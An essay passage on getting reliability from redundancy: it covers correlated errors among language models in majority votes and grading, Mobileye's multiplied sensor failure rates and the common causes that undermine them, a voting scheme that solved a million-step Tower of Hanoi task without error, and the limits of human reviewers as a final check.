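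Two versions can also be useful without a vote, if the system has a safe response when their outputs differ. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its two programs gave different results. On the Airbus A310, a lasting difference disconnected computer control of the slats and flaps, and the crew could still land safely. Such a comparison misses only the failures that both programs share.

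### Language models that share wrong answers

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, but language models have made it cheap enough to try again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Whether this works depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. For another set of 349 models and harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

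Faulty answer keys probably explain part of this. The questions came from MMLU and a related exam. When a question's key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error. This affects accurate models most, which could be one reason their errors look more alike.

Voting among models helps less when they make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions (0.8 nines), while the best single model was right on 90.5% (1.0). At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote couldn't identify which. Shared errors also affect grading. Kim and colleagues found that a model overrates less accurate models when it grades them, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too.

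### Mobileye's separate sensor systems

Mobileye, which develops self-driving systems, makes the best-known argument for multiplying failure rates. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. A production car would contain both systems, and Mobileye multiplies their separate probabilities of missing a critical object to estimate the car's probability of missing it.

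Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, works through the numbers for Intel. If each system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the two fail together once in:

10⁴ × 10⁴ = 10⁸ hours, or eight nines per hour

Redundancy is appealing because testing each system separately takes much less time than testing them together. By the rule of three, 30,000 failure-free hours are enough to show that one system meets its target, and 100 cars could drive them in under two weeks. Testing the combined system directly to eight nines would take the same cars about 340 years.

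However, the result depends on the unit of time. The same calculation in minutes gives one joint failure in six billion hours. The two systems' failures must overlap, so the joint failure rate depends on how long each failure lasts. If failures are brief and independent, Weast's figure overstates that rate.

Common causes of failure matter more, and they make the formula too optimistic. A correlation of only 0.01 between failures in the same hour raises its result to about 10⁻⁶ per hour, or six nines instead of eight. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), an early statement of Mobileye's approach, assumes only approximate independence and recognises that fog, rain and snow can affect more than one sensor. Julitz and Tordeux (2024), in *Reliability of Redundant M-Out-Of-N Architectures With Dependent Components*, list other common causes that the car industry's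 safety standard requires engineers to consider, including shared inputs, shared resources and components of the same type. A pedestrian hidden behind a van is hard for both cameras and lidar to detect. Two good sensor systems also can't correct a fault in the software that plans the car's path.

Engineers could try to measure the correlation, but Gottschalk and colleagues show that this takes almost as many trials as testing the whole system directly. To support a claim of eight nines, engineers would have to show that r is no more than about 10⁻⁴. Even if r is really zero, that takes around 270 million trials, compared with 300 million for the whole system. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs.

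Mobileye's design may still be much safer than a single system, but two separate tests are not enough evidence to claim eight nines.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works far better when errors vary from one attempt to the next. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of completing it without an error.

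The researchers made a separate call to a language model for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the program kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If p is the chance that one vote is right, and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability:

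pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.999 and an answer needs a lead of k = 3 votes, the chance of selecting a wrong answer is about 10⁻⁹ per move. This gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect solution, compared with only about 35% for a lead of two votes. The actual run made no errors.

It needed at least three votes per move, or more than 3.1 million calls. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that they estimate saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. In theory, the number of votes needed per move grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. But if each call had to produce several moves, the cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call, because whole sequences would rarely match.

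Even here, some errors were correlated. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, so the program discarded very long or badly formatted answers instead of repairing them. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers for that move, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end. If it had made this mistake more than half the time, extra votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

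The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Each move has one correct answer, so a program can compare votes by exact match, and everything needed to find that answer fits in a short prompt. The error rate per move also stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. They supplied the strategy, so the result shows that a model can follow a plan reliably but doesn't test whether it can make one. In legal research or medicine, people may not know how to divide the work into such small steps, and correct answers may be worded differently, which would prevent exact matching.

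### People as the last check

A reviewer who catches 90% of a network's errors adds one nine, and one who catches half adds 0.3. Reviewers can also change correct answers to wrong ones, which matters more as the network improves. Suppose a network has an error rate of 0.1%, and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors but spoils 0.5% of its correct answers:

0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0052, or 2.3 nines instead of three

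Reviewers also find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. Someone who reviews 200 outputs a day will see an error about once a week if the network is 99.9% accurate, and about once in ten weeks if it is 99.99% accurate. The distracted operator in Uber's Tempe crash may be an example, but one case can't show how often this happens.

PRAIM allows a rough estimate of how much human review adds. Among the mammograms tagged as normal, radiologists found over 40% fewer cancers with AI than without it. If the whole difference arose because the tag made them less watchful, their check on the tag would add less than 0.4 nines. But the radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI, so the tag's true effect on their watchfulness could be much smaller.

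People and networks can also find the same cases hard, as the human and machine transcribers of telephone calls did, so the correlation formula applies to human reviewers too. If the reviewer decides before seeing the network's answer, as in PRAIM's safety net, the network influences the reviewer less but also saves less work, because the reviewer has to do the whole task.

It is hard to measure how well people catch very rare errors. At an error rate of one in 10,000, a reviewer would have to check about a million outputs to encounter 100 errors, and somebody else would have to find the ones the reviewer missed. Planting known errors among the outputs is much quicker, but if the planted errors are far more common than real ones, reviewers may be more alert during the test than usual. An employer could avoid this by planting errors all the time, which might also keep reviewers watchful.
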